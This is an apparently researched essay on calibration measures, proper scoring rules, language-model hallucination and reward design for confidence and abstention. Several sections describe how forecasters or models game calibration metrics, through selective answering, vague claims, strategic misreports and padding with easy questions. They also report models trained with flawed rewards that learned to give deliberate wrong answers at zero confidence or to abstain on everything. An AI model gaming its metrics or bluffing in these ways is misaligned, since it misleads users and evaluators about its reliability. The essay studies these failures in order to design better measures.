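In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) tested a program that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and is right 85% of the time. They estimated its accuracy on 10,000 photographs, then used that number as its confidence in every answer on 40,000 others. This gave an ECE of 0.002, compared with 0.026 for temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all the logits by one number. The program's answers were the same in both cases, so a comparison using only accuracy and ECE would have favored the constant confidence. Its Brier score was worse, at 0.275 against 0.220 for temperature scaling.

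A system can also avoid miscalibration by refusing every question. Calibration is a condition on the claims that a system holds at each credence, and van Fraassen applies it only to credences that the person has used. A system that makes no claims therefore cannot violate the condition. ECE is undefined in this case, because calculating it requires dividing by the number of claims, which is 0.

A system that chooses which questions to answer can be well calibrated by answering only easy ones. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about capital cities with 99% confidence, gets 99 right and refuses 900 questions about medicine. It is perfectly calibrated on the questions it answered. *Improving Predictor Reliability with Selective Recalibration* (2024) proves, for a simplified mathematical model, that discarding some cases and rescaling the confidence on the rest can reduce expected calibration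 error (ECE) to exactly 0. This can be useful to a doctor, who may want a tool that handles clear cases reliably and declines the others. But the tool's record is misleading if it omits how many cases the tool declined.

Vague claims are hard to get wrong. Asked when the battle of Waterloo took place, a system could answer "between 1000 and 2000" with 99.9% confidence. Calibration depends on credences and truth values, not on how much each claim rules out. Van Fraassen saw that there is a tradeoff between informativeness and truth, because a bolder theory is more likely to be false. But the informativeness he found in the Brier score is the closeness of credences to 0 and 1, so a vague claim held with 99.9% confidence counts as highly informative.

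Finally, a forecaster can improve measured calibration by adding questions whose frequencies are known, such as van Fraassen's die tosses. Suppose a forecaster has credence 1/6 in rain and 1/6 in no rain. Exactly one of the two claims is true, so the credences miss the actual frequency, 1/2, by 0.333. The forecaster then adds 1,000 die tosses, with credence 1/6 that each will come up six. If 167 do, 168 of the 1,002 claims are true and the gap shrinks to 0.001. This works because the usual measures pool all claims with the same credence, whatever their subject.

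### Cancelling one error with another

A forecaster can also improve a poor calibration record by making errors in the opposite direction. Suppose a forecaster has said 70% on ten days, and it rained on only four of them. On each of the next ten days, the forecaster is certain it will rain, and it does. Saying 70% again would make the record perfectly calibrated, with rain on 14 of 20 days, while the honest forecast of 100% would leave the first ten forecasts miscalibrated.

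| Forecast on the last ten days | Rainy days among those forecast at 70% | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 14 of 20 | 0 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 4 of 10 | 0.15 | 0.165 |

The misreport works because errors within a group cancel. The first ten forecasts predicted three more rainy days than occurred, and the last ten predicted three fewer. The Brier score squares each error separately, so the new errors increase the penalty. They also mislead anyone planning an outdoor wedding in the second period, because the forecast gives a 30% chance of a dry day when there is no chance of one.

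This can benefit even a forecaster who knows every probability exactly and has made no mistakes. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes events that come in threes: a fair coin toss, then an event certain not to happen, then one certain to happen. The honest forecasts are 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 300 events, the frequency of heads among the 100 tosses will typically differ from 50% by about four percentage points, so the honest forecaster gets an ECE of about 0.013.

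A strategic forecaster gets a calibration error of exactly 0. If the coin lands heads, they say 50% again for the event that is certain not to happen. If it lands tails, they say 50% for the event that is certain to happen. Every group of three events therefore adds one success and one failure to the record at 50%. But the expected Brier score doubles, from 0.083 to 0.167, because the forecaster is hiding what they know about one event in three.

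### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster can cancel errors in this way only if they know more about some events than they admit. A forecaster who knows nothing about the subject can also guarantee good calibration in the long run, but under the usual definition of calibration they must randomize their forecasts to do so.

Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed why a deterministic rule can't guarantee calibration. Such a rule gives exactly one forecast for any given history, so the chance of rain could depend on the forecast. Suppose that when the rule gives a forecast of x, the chance of rain is x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and 1 − x otherwise. When the forecast is 70%, for example, the chance is 30%. The chance never equals the forecast, so if the rule gives the same forecast again and again, the frequency of rain on those days will approach a different number.

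Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who randomizes can avoid this. They treat forecasting as a game against an opponent who chooses the weather. As Gupta and Ramdas (2022) explain in *Faster online calibration without randomization*, researchers usually let this opponent see everything the forecaster does except the random draw. The forecaster can make the long-run gap between forecasts and frequencies as small as they like, whatever weather the opponent chooses.

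Foster and Vohra (2011) give a short proof in *Calibration: Respice, Adspice, Prospice*. Suppose first that the opponent has to announce a strategy, possibly a randomized one, in advance. The forecaster can then calculate the chance of rain each day, given the weather so far, and announce it to the nearest 1%. Over a long enough run, these forecasts will be close to calibrated. The minimax theorem applies to games with finitely many strategies in which one player's gain is the other's loss. It shows that if both players may randomize, knowing the other's strategy in advance doesn't improve the result a player can guarantee. So some randomized strategy does just as well for a forecaster who knows nothing about the opponent's strategy.

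The minimax proof shows that a strategy exists but doesn't give a practical one. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives an algorithm that randomizes only between two very close forecasts, so the random draw hides at most the last digit of the forecast.

Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of rain in steps of 10%. For each possible forecast, the forecaster keeps a running total of surplus rain, the number of rainy days that followed that forecast minus the number it predicted. The total at 0% can't be negative and the total at 100% can't be positive, so there must be two neighbouring forecasts where the lower has no shortfall and the higher has no surplus. If these are 40%, with a surplus of 3 days, and 50%, with a shortfall of 2, the forecaster says 40% with probability 2/5 and 50% with probability 3/5.

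Depending on the draw, rain would either increase the surplus at 40% or reduce the shortfall at 50%. A dry day would either reduce that surplus or increase that shortfall. With these probabilities, the effects nearly cancel on average. The sum of the squared totals is now 3² + 2² = 13, and its expected value after the next day is about 13.5 whether or not it rains. If the steps between forecasts are small enough, the sum grows so slowly that the totals become negligible as a share of all days.

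Randomizing is necessary only because the usual definition of calibration evaluates each forecast value separately, however close the values are. Foster and Hart (2015), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, and Finite Recall*, show that deterministic methods can guarantee calibration if the measure combines nearby forecasts. Suppose it rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. A forecaster who alternates between 49.9% and 50.1% will see rain after every forecast of 49.9% and never after 50.1%. The forecaster is very badly calibrated by the usual definition, but when the two forecasts are combined, the average forecast is 50% and it rains on half the days.

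None of these methods uses any meteorology. Foster and Vohra conclude that calibration can't distinguish a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather from one who knows its true probabilities. Stricter tests have a similar weakness. One such test checks calibration on selected days, as in Dawid's theorem, using every selection a computer program could make from past outcomes. Alvaro Sandroni, Rann Smorodinsky and Vohra showed that an ignorant forecaster can eventually pass all these checks.

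Sandroni also proved a more general result. If a test ends after a fixed number of days, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities is nearly certain to pass it, then some randomized method is nearly certain to pass it without knowing anything about those probabilities. However, such a method may need far more computation than the test. Lance Fortnow and Vohra devised a quick test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, a problem so hard that much encryption depends on it.

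How much this weakens calibration as evidence of knowledge depends on the setting. The methods above require the outcome of each forecast before making the next one. A language model that answers test questions without feedback can't adjust its record this way. If its answers are well calibrated, that probably reflects some knowledge, though perhaps only of its average accuracy on questions of that kind.

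Calibrated forecasts are also useful in a limited way, even from an ignorant forecaster. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) note that people who act on perfectly calibrated forecasts never do worse overall than they would by always acting on the base rate.

### Measures that don't reward misreporting

Since 2024, computer scientists have looked for calibration measures that give forecasters no reason to misreport. Haghtalab and colleagues set out three requirements. A measure is truthful if a forecaster who knows the chance of each event minimizes their expected error by reporting that chance. It is complete if the average error of correct probabilities approaches zero as the record grows, and sound if the average error of clearly wrong ones does not. ECE is complete and sound but not truthful. The Brier score is truthful and sound but not complete,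 since someone who says 50% for every toss of a fair coin scores 0.25 no matter how long the record is.

Haghtalab and colleagues proposed a measure that combines similar forecasts and averages the calibration error over random subsets of days. A forecaster who misreports to balance the whole record still leaves many of these subsets unbalanced, and so gains little. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant multiple of the lowest error anyone could achieve.

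Hartline and colleagues studied the simpler case in which a system makes all its forecasts before learning any outcomes, as in most tests of language models. Even in this case, honest forecasts can get a worse ECE than a constant guess. Suppose the true chances of many claims range evenly from 1/3 to 2/3. Honest forecasts will almost all be different, so without bins each forms its own group and misses its outcome by at least 1/3. A forecaster who always says 50% puts all the claims in one group, and the forecaster's ECE approaches 0 as the number of claims grows.

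Hartline and colleagues solved this with two bins, separated by a boundary at a random point between 0 and 1. In each bin, one adds up the differences between forecasts and outcomes and squares the total. The measure is the sum of the two squares divided by T², where T is the number of claims, averaged over all positions of the boundary. If the outcomes are independent and claim t has a true chance of p_t, then

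expected error = error measured against the true chances + (1/T²) Σ p_t(1 − p_t).

Honest forecasts make the first term 0, and no forecast can change the second, so honesty gives the lowest expected error.

The usual squared calibration error lacks this property because it also divides each bin's squared total by the number of claims in the bin. Random variation then adds a similar amount to the error for every bin, so a forecaster can lower its expected error by using fewer bins. This is why, in Seidenfeld's argument, System B could expect to look better calibrated by saying 0.5 for everything.

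But a truthful calibration measure still gives little reward for knowledge. Suppose half of a large population of claims have a 0.8 chance of being true and the other half have a 0.2 chance, and a test draws 1,000 of them at random. Under the two-bin measure, a system that assigns each claim its true chance has an expected error of 0.00016, and a system that assigns 0.5 to every claim has an expected error of 0.00025. Both errors are practically zero, whereas the systems' expected Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.25. Any complete measure will have this weakness, because a system that always gives the base rate is calibrated.

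The small difference can still help rank systems. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, prove that under a truthful measure, the more informative of two calibrated systems never has the larger expected error. When they compared versions of an image classifier using 5 bins and then 2,000, the relationship between calibration and predictive quality reversed under the usual confidence-based error but stayed the same under their truthful measures.

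*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proves that no complete and sound measure can be perfectly truthful when outcomes arrive one at a time. The paper's example is a run of fair coin tosses followed by an equally long run of events that are certain to happen. With ten of each, there is a 1 in 1,024 chance that all the tosses land tails, which makes the record at 50% no heads out of ten. If the forecaster keeps saying 50% for the ten certain events, the record becomes ten successes out of 20, which looks perfectly calibrated. For long enough runs, a complete and sound measure that ignores the order of events must give this misreport a lower error than honest forecasts. A longer proof covers measures that depend on order.

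Opportunities to gain from misreporting can be extremely rare, so the expected gain can be tiny. Gokul and colleagues constructed complete and sound measures under which the ratio of an honest forecaster's expected error to the minimum possible approaches 1 almost exponentially fast as the record grows. They started with an existing calibration measure, subtracted an allowance for random variation and added a small multiple of the Brier score.

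Qiao and Zhao proved that a complete calibration measure can't in general be close to truthful and also limit the losses of everyone who acts on the forecasts. Decisions can change abruptly when a forecast crosses a threshold, which gives forecasters new reasons to misreport. The conflict largely disappears if small random disturbances affect the chances.

### What a strictly proper score can block

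Suppose an examiner gives a system a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, requires a credence for each and calculates the Brier score. The system can't add easy questions or make the claims vaguer, because the examiner wrote the list. Misreporting a credence to offset an earlier error only adds to the penalty. The system can still report the base rate every time, but if it has more information than that, using it would improve its expected score.

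Randomizing forecasts doesn't make up for ignorance either. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right, while another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0 and the second has a score of 0.25. Foster and Vohra's theorem guarantees that the calibration part of the Brier score will be good, but not that the forecasts will separate wet days from dry ones.

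Calibration is also the easier part to add afterwards. Someone who knows nothing about the weather could listen to an expert and, whenever the expert says 80%, give as their own forecast the percentage of times it has rained after the expert's earlier 80% forecasts. Foster and Hart call this "calibeating". In the long run, the imitator's Brier score is at least as good as the expert's would have been with perfect calibration, but the imitator depends on the expert to distinguish days when rain is more likely from days when it is less likely.

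The choice of score can affect which expert sorts the days best. *Proper Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2026) describes two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom does at least as well as the other under the Brier score but worse under a different proper score. A score is also hard to interpret without a comparison. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.25 could know nothing, or could know everything there is to know about a fair coin. For this reason, Foster and Vohra consider proper scores good for comparing two forecasters but not for validating one when nobody knows the true probabilities.

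The examiner must also decide how to treat blanks. If the Brier score covers only the questions that the system answers, the system can again skip the hard ones without penalty. A system that gave 100 correct answers with 100% confidence would get a perfect score of 0, even if it left 900 other questions blank. To prevent this, the examiner needs to penalize blanks.

Open questions are harder to score because the system supplies both the answer and the confidence. It can earn a perfect Brier score by stating 100% confidence in a range wide enough to be sure of containing the right answer, such as "between 1000 and 2000". It can also earn one by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, such as "Paris" for the capital of Australia.

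Lu and colleagues found a similar problem in multiple-choice tests that score only a system's confidence in its top answer. If an answer has a chance q of being right and the system honestly states q, the expected Brier penalty is q(1 − q). This is 0.09 for an answer with a 90% chance of being right, and also for one with a 10% chance. Their solution, applied to a single answer, amounts to adding 1 to the penalty if the answer is wrong. The expected penalty becomes

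q(1 − q) + (1 − q) = 1 − q²,

which is lowest for the answer most likely to be right. That removes the incentive to say "Paris", but not the incentive to be vague, since "between 1000 and 2000" is a correct answer.

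## Can scoring reward answers without rewarding guesses?

An examiner can discourage blank answers by giving them no credit. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Guessing then never lowers the score. A model that knows none of 1,000 people's birthdays would score 0 if it admitted this, but if it guessed a date for each, it could expect to score between two and three points while giving about 997 wrong answers.

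Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations, plausible falsehoods that a model states with confidence, persist because of this kind of grading. They compare models to students who bluff in exams, and prove that if every response earns 1 or 0 and abstaining always earns 0, abstaining is never the best choice, because at least one answer has some chance of being right. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit for admitting uncertainty, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains a falsehood.

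Such grading can make the less reliable of two models look better. SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and its results are usually reported as accuracy, which here means the share of questions a model answers correctly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that OpenAI's o4-mini slightly beats GPT-5-mini on this measure. But o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three quarters of them wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors.

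### Must a calibrated model make things up?

Grading can explain why hallucinations persist through later training, but they begin in pretraining. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved that a model that predicts text well will produce some falsehoods even if its training text contains none.

The theorem is about arbitrary facts, which nobody could infer from other facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday. For simplicity, it assumes that the model generates text without a prompt, that the training documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, and that each document states at most one such fact. It also assumes that false claims of this kind vastly outnumber true ones and that, after training, no unseen claim is much more likely to be true than the others.

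The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the training documents state a fact that no other document states, then about a fifth of new documents will state a fact that is missing from the training data. A model whose probabilities match the frequencies in text must therefore reserve about a fifth of its probability for claims it has never seen. It has no way to pick out the true ones, and nearly all of them are false, so about a fifth of what it generates will be false. For n training documents, the exact result, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

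hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once − miscalibration − 300 × (number of facts / number of possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

This bound is useless for birthdays, because there are only 364 wrong dates for each right one and 300/364 is 0.82. The version in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is much tighter and also allows for prompts and for training text that includes "I don't know". If a fifth of 100 million training examples are birthdays that appear only once, it gives a hallucination rate of at least 18% minus the miscalibration.

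Kalai and colleagues derive their bound from a more general connection between generating statements and recognizing valid ones. They use a test in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can take the test by accepting statements it gives a probability above a certain cutoff. If a calibrated model misclassifies 10% of them, it will generate errors at least about 20% of the time, provided possible errors greatly outnumber valid statements. The connection also applies to mistakes unrelated to rare facts. For example, when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, probably because it processes text in tokens rather than letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly.

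The title of the 2023 paper is more alarming than its theorem. "Calibrated" here means that the model produces each claim about as often as the claim occurs in text, not that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. A model is calibrated in the ordinary sense, and rarely hallucinates, if it says "I don't know" about every unfamiliar birthday and is 99% confident of answers that are right 99% of the time. Kalai and Vempala deny that hallucination is inevitable. They also find no statistical reason for models to hallucinate about arithmetic, or about facts that appear many times in the training data. Most real publications appear in many places, so invented references to books and articles need another explanation, such as a model's limited capacity.

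### Putting a price on errors

Kalai and colleagues propose to tell the model in the prompt how confident it should be before it answers. If the confidence threshold is t, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with a credence of p in its best answer then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

by answering. This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so answering pays only above the threshold.

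With t = 0.75, the penalty for an error is 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 paper.) If a model's credence in its answer is 0.6, its expected score from answering is 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. If its credence is 0.9, its expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 points, so it should answer. A threshold of 0 gives ordinary grading, and a threshold of 0.9 raises the penalty to 9 points.

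Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea, used in India's entrance exams for engineering and medical schools and in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues add that the benchmarks developers already compete on should use such penalties and state them in the instructions. If the penalty is secret, whether a cautious or a bold model scores best depends on how large the penalty is. If the prompt states it, a single model can score best at every penalty by adjusting how often it abstains. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. An auditor can check for it by comparing a model's right and wrong answers under different penalties, without asking the model for a numerical confidence estimate.

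In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested the idea on four leading models from late 2025. They used a simple method to reduce hallucinations, in which the model answers a question twice, judges whether its answers agree, and abstains if they don't. The table shows the results on SimpleQA when the prompt didn't mention scoring. The percentages are calculated from two scores in the paper, the share of right answers and that share minus the share of wrong ones.

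| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, with check | Wrong, with check | Abstained, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed many more wrong answers than right ones, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. For Gemini 3 Pro, it removed 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones per 100 questions, so using it makes sense if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses more than about half a point.

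Stating the rule helped even without the check. With a 1-point penalty for each error, Grok 4 scored 0.02 per question when the prompt left out the penalty and 0.22 when the prompt included it. The models also abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not nearly enough. With penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to leave every question blank.

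With the rule stated, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. The result at zero is less impressive because the procedure was different. Abstaining could not help there, so the model picked the better of its two answers, which raised accuracy by one or two percentage points.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely tell a chatbot how much an error would harm them. A model that responds well to stated thresholds would still have to guess the right threshold in an ordinary conversation. The scheme also treats all errors alike, although misstating an elevator's capacity limit is much worse than expanding an acronym incorrectly.

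### Rewarding the answer and the confidence together

A single threshold reveals little about a model's credences. With t = 0.75, models with credences of 0.76 and 0.99 both answer and get the same score if they are right. The examiner can learn more by asking for both an answer and the model's confidence in it. But if the examiner grades only the confidence, a model can get a perfect Brier score by deliberately giving a wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0.

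Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this with a reward that also counts whether the answer is right. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the stated confidence. The reward is

c − (q − c)².

If the answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The Brier score is strictly proper, so for any given answer the model maximizes its expected reward by reporting q = p. That expected reward is p², which is highest for the answer most likely to be right. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.6 in "Canberra" and 0.3 in "Sydney". If it reports its credence honestly, its expected reward is 0.36 for "Canberra" and 0.09 for "Sydney". A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 gets no reward, and answering "Canberra" with a confidence of 1 has an expected reward of only 0.20.

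This is the remedy that Lu and colleagues found for multiple-choice tests, with a reward in place of the penalty. It is also closely related to the confidence threshold. Suppose an examiner gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining, which creates the same incentives as the penalty of t/(1 − t). The examiner poses each question at every threshold from 0 to 1, and the model answers whenever t is below its confidence q. Averaging over thresholds yields the Brier score, just as averaging over ticket prices does in Schervish's theorem. Adding 1 to the reward of Damani and colleagues and halving the result gives exactly the model's average score, so a model that maximizes their reward also maximizes its average score across all thresholds, weighted equally.

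The logarithmic score is strictly proper too, but it doesn't work here. If it replaces the Brier penalty, the expected reward for an honest report is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Chance that the answer is right | Expected reward with the Brier penalty | Expected reward with the logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
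| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

With the logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average than one with a 30% chance. A deliberate error scores higher than any honest attempt unless the model's best answer has at least about a 65% chance of being right. A bigger reward for right answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. If a right answer earns 5 points instead of 1, a deliberate error still scores higher when the best answer has less than about a 2% chance of being right.

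Damani and colleagues prove a general condition. For an answer held at confidence p, the penalty if it is right must not exceed the penalty if it is wrong by more than the points for being right. With the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so one point for a right answer is just enough. With the logarithmic score, it is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0. If a right answer earned only half a point under the Brier score, a deliberately wrong answer would score better on average whenever the best answer had less than a 50% chance of being right.

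They confirmed this in a small prediction game. Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, saw up to five random draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. The instructions let it answer "−1" with a confidence of 0 if it was very unsure. After training with the Brier penalty, the model was right 34.4% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.02. With the logarithmic penalty, it learned to answer "−1" in nearly every case, which gave it perfect calibration but no right answers.

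The flaw doesn't always matter in practice. The same model, trained with the logarithmic penalty on ordinary factual questions, reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the Brier penalty, and showed no sign of giving wrong answers on purpose. The instructions for this task did not suggest that strategy, and a model may not discover it by itself.

### Training models on these rewards

The experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many responses and software scores them, then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring ones more likely. The standard reward for questions with checkable answers is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, which encourages guessing.

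Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which each answer requires combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets, ranging from trivia to graduate-level science.

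| Reward in training | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Accuracy on six other sets | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness, with half a point for abstaining | 62.1% | 0.31 | 0.32 | 54% | 0.35 |
| Brier penalty only | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Correctness minus Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

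As predicted, training with the Brier penalty alone led the model to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, although it could answer questions competently when this training began. The combined reward barely reduced accuracy and lowered the ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03.

That improvement is smaller than it looks. A model that is right 62.1% of the time and states 62.1% confidence in every answer gets an ECE of 0 and a Brier score of about 0.235. The trained model's Brier score of 0.21 is only slightly better, so its confidence is only modestly good at separating right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer has a 0.69 chance of having higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.50 would mean that confidence carries no information. Training on correctness alone gave exactly 0.50, so the combined reward did make the model's confidence more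 informative.

The reward affected calibration more than the instructions did. In training with the combined reward, the model wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty before stating a confidence. Asking the model trained on correctness alone to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Telling the model trained on the combined reward to skip the analysis raised its ECE from 0.03 to 0.09 and shortened its responses by more than half.

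The results on unfamiliar questions are weaker, and an average ECE of 0.21 is still poor. ECE on a single dataset can also mislead in either direction. The model trained only on correctness stated 85% to 100% confidence whatever the question, so it looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, where all the models were right about 90% of the time.

The combined reward had similar effects on other models. On HotpotQA, it reduced the ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3-8B, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point for both. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 15,000 mathematics problems, its accuracy on mathematics was almost the same under both rewards (72.7% and 72.9%), and the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

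One version of the mathematics model, which was first trained on written examples of uncertainty analysis, was even better calibrated, but its accuracy on other subjects dropped to 43.8%. It often reached the right answer in its reasoning, then gave an unrelated number as its final answer. Adding a prompt instruction not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%. Calibration figures alone would not have revealed the fault, because even before the prompt change, this version's average ECE on other subjects was 0.18, compared with 0.25 for the version without this initial training.

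Rewards for abstaining have a different weakness. The model learns only whether its confidence is above or below the threshold, and it may stop attempting hard questions and so never learn to answer them. Damani and colleagues offer this as an explanation for the poor calibration of their abstention-trained model. Their test also didn't allow that model to abstain, so it was a poor match for the model's training.

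Such rewards may still be the better tool for a developer who mainly wants fewer false answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found, across several models and datasets, that changing the reward for "I don't know" directly controls the tradeoff between accuracy and hallucination. But each reward fixes one confidence threshold. A method called TruthRL, for example, gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, so its models learn to answer when they are more than 50% confident. A hospital that wanted a 90% threshold would need to train another model. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) instead trains a single model to follow whatever threshold the prompt states, which is the behavioral calibration that Kalai and colleagues had in mind. It reports that the model largely keeps its general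 abilities and that its calibration is competitive with other methods.

Training with error penalties can also get stuck. A common method has the model answer the same question several times and reinforces the responses that score above the average for that question. If every response is "I don't know", they all score 0, so none is above average and the model has nothing to learn from. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) warns that abstention can remove the learning signal in this way and also disable the penalty meant to keep a model close to its starting point.

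Researchers must also decide what counts as abstaining. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) used a second language model to sort the responses of two small models, Qwen 3 (4B) and Gemma 4 (E2B), into answers, abstentions, and claims that the question is unanswerable. Saying that nobody could answer a question from the information given is itself a claim, and it may be false. If a grader treats that claim as "I don't know", the model isn't penalized when it is wrong.

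Some methods don't ask the model to state its confidence. *CalibraRL* (2026), which trains models to answer from supplied documents or abstain, instead uses the average probability of the answer's tokens. In the HotpotQA experiment, this average separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than the trained model's stated confidence did (0.72 against 0.69), but its ECE was 0.36. A model has usually settled on an answer in its reasoning before it writes the final one, so the answer's tokens have probabilities near 1 whether or not it is true. The average can help decide which answers to withhold, but it is a poor estimate of the chance that an answer is right.

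### What a good answer needs besides confidence

All these rewards still favour vague answers. If a model has a credence of 0.8 that the battle of Waterloo took place in 1815, its expected combined reward is 0.64 for answering "1815", but more than 0.99 for answering "between 1000 and 2000".

Philosophers have studied the related question of how confident a person must be to assert something. Many hold that assertion requires knowledge, or even certainty. They point out that "Miriam will lose the lottery, but I don't know that she'll lose" sounds wrong, while "I think Miriam will lose, but I don't know that she'll lose" sounds fine. This is easy to explain if a person must know something to assert it, but not to think it.

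*Assertion is Weak* (Mandelkern and Dorst, 2022) argues that the standard for assertion is much lower. Liam knows that John is bringing takeout, and thinks it 55% likely to be Indian, 25% Chinese, 15% Thai and 5% Italian. If someone asks what John will bring, it isn't odd for Liam to say "He'll bring Indian". In another example, Claire has bought 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and 1,500 colleagues have bought one each. If someone asks who will win, "It'll be Claire" seems a reasonable reply, although she has only a 1/4 chance. A host who has 98 acceptances for a gala can say that 98 guests will come, even if each has an independent 1% chance of dropping out, which leaves only a 37% chance that all of them come.

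Defenders of the strong standard could reply that these are predictions or guesses, which have looser standards than assertions. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that this works only if assertions can be identified without mentioning the standard, and they know of no way to do this. They add that "but I don't know that" sounds just as wrong after a prediction or a guess, where everyone agrees that knowledge isn't required. So the fact that it sounds wrong after an assertion can't show that assertion requires knowledge.

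They propose instead that speakers trade accuracy against informativity, which is how much the listener learns from an answer. "It won't be Claire" is three times as likely to be true as "It'll be Claire", but it rules out only one of 1,501 possible winners. A fixed confidence threshold is therefore a poor test of a good answer, because a threshold of 0.7 would exclude the useful "It'll be Claire" and allow the nearly useless "It won't be Claire".

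A scoring rule could reward answers for being informative as well as true. Suppose a true answer earns one point each time it halves the range of possible years, starting from the thousand years between 1000 and 2000. If true, "1815" then earns about 10 points, "the 1810s" about 6.6, and "between 1000 and 2000" none. For a model with a credence of 0.8 in the year and 0.97 in the decade, the expected score is 8 points for the year and 6.4 for the decade, so it should name the year. If its credence in the year is only 0.5, the expected score for the year falls to 5 points, so it should name the decade. The rule would still need a penalty for errors, since otherwise a wild guess at the year would have a higher expected score than no answer. No scoring rule can determine how large that penalty should be, because that is a question about values.

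Behavioral calibration also takes informativeness into account, because the model should give the most useful response that clears the confidence threshold. If a model is 60% sure of a birthday and 95% sure of the season, and the threshold is 75%, it should say "sometime in autumn". Right-or-wrong grading gives the model no reason to do this, since an examiner who wants a date will mark the season wrong.

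The argument for weak assertion doesn't justify a chatbot's bluffs. Mandelkern and Dorst think that the standard for assertion varies with context, and most of their examples concern the future, where everyone knows that little is certain. In another example, a game-show contestant says they don't know when the Seven Years' War began, and the host tells them to guess. The contestant can then fairly say "The war started in 1760," although it began in 1756. Someone who asks a chatbot about the dose of a medicine hasn't invited a guess and usually can't tell one from a well-supported answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

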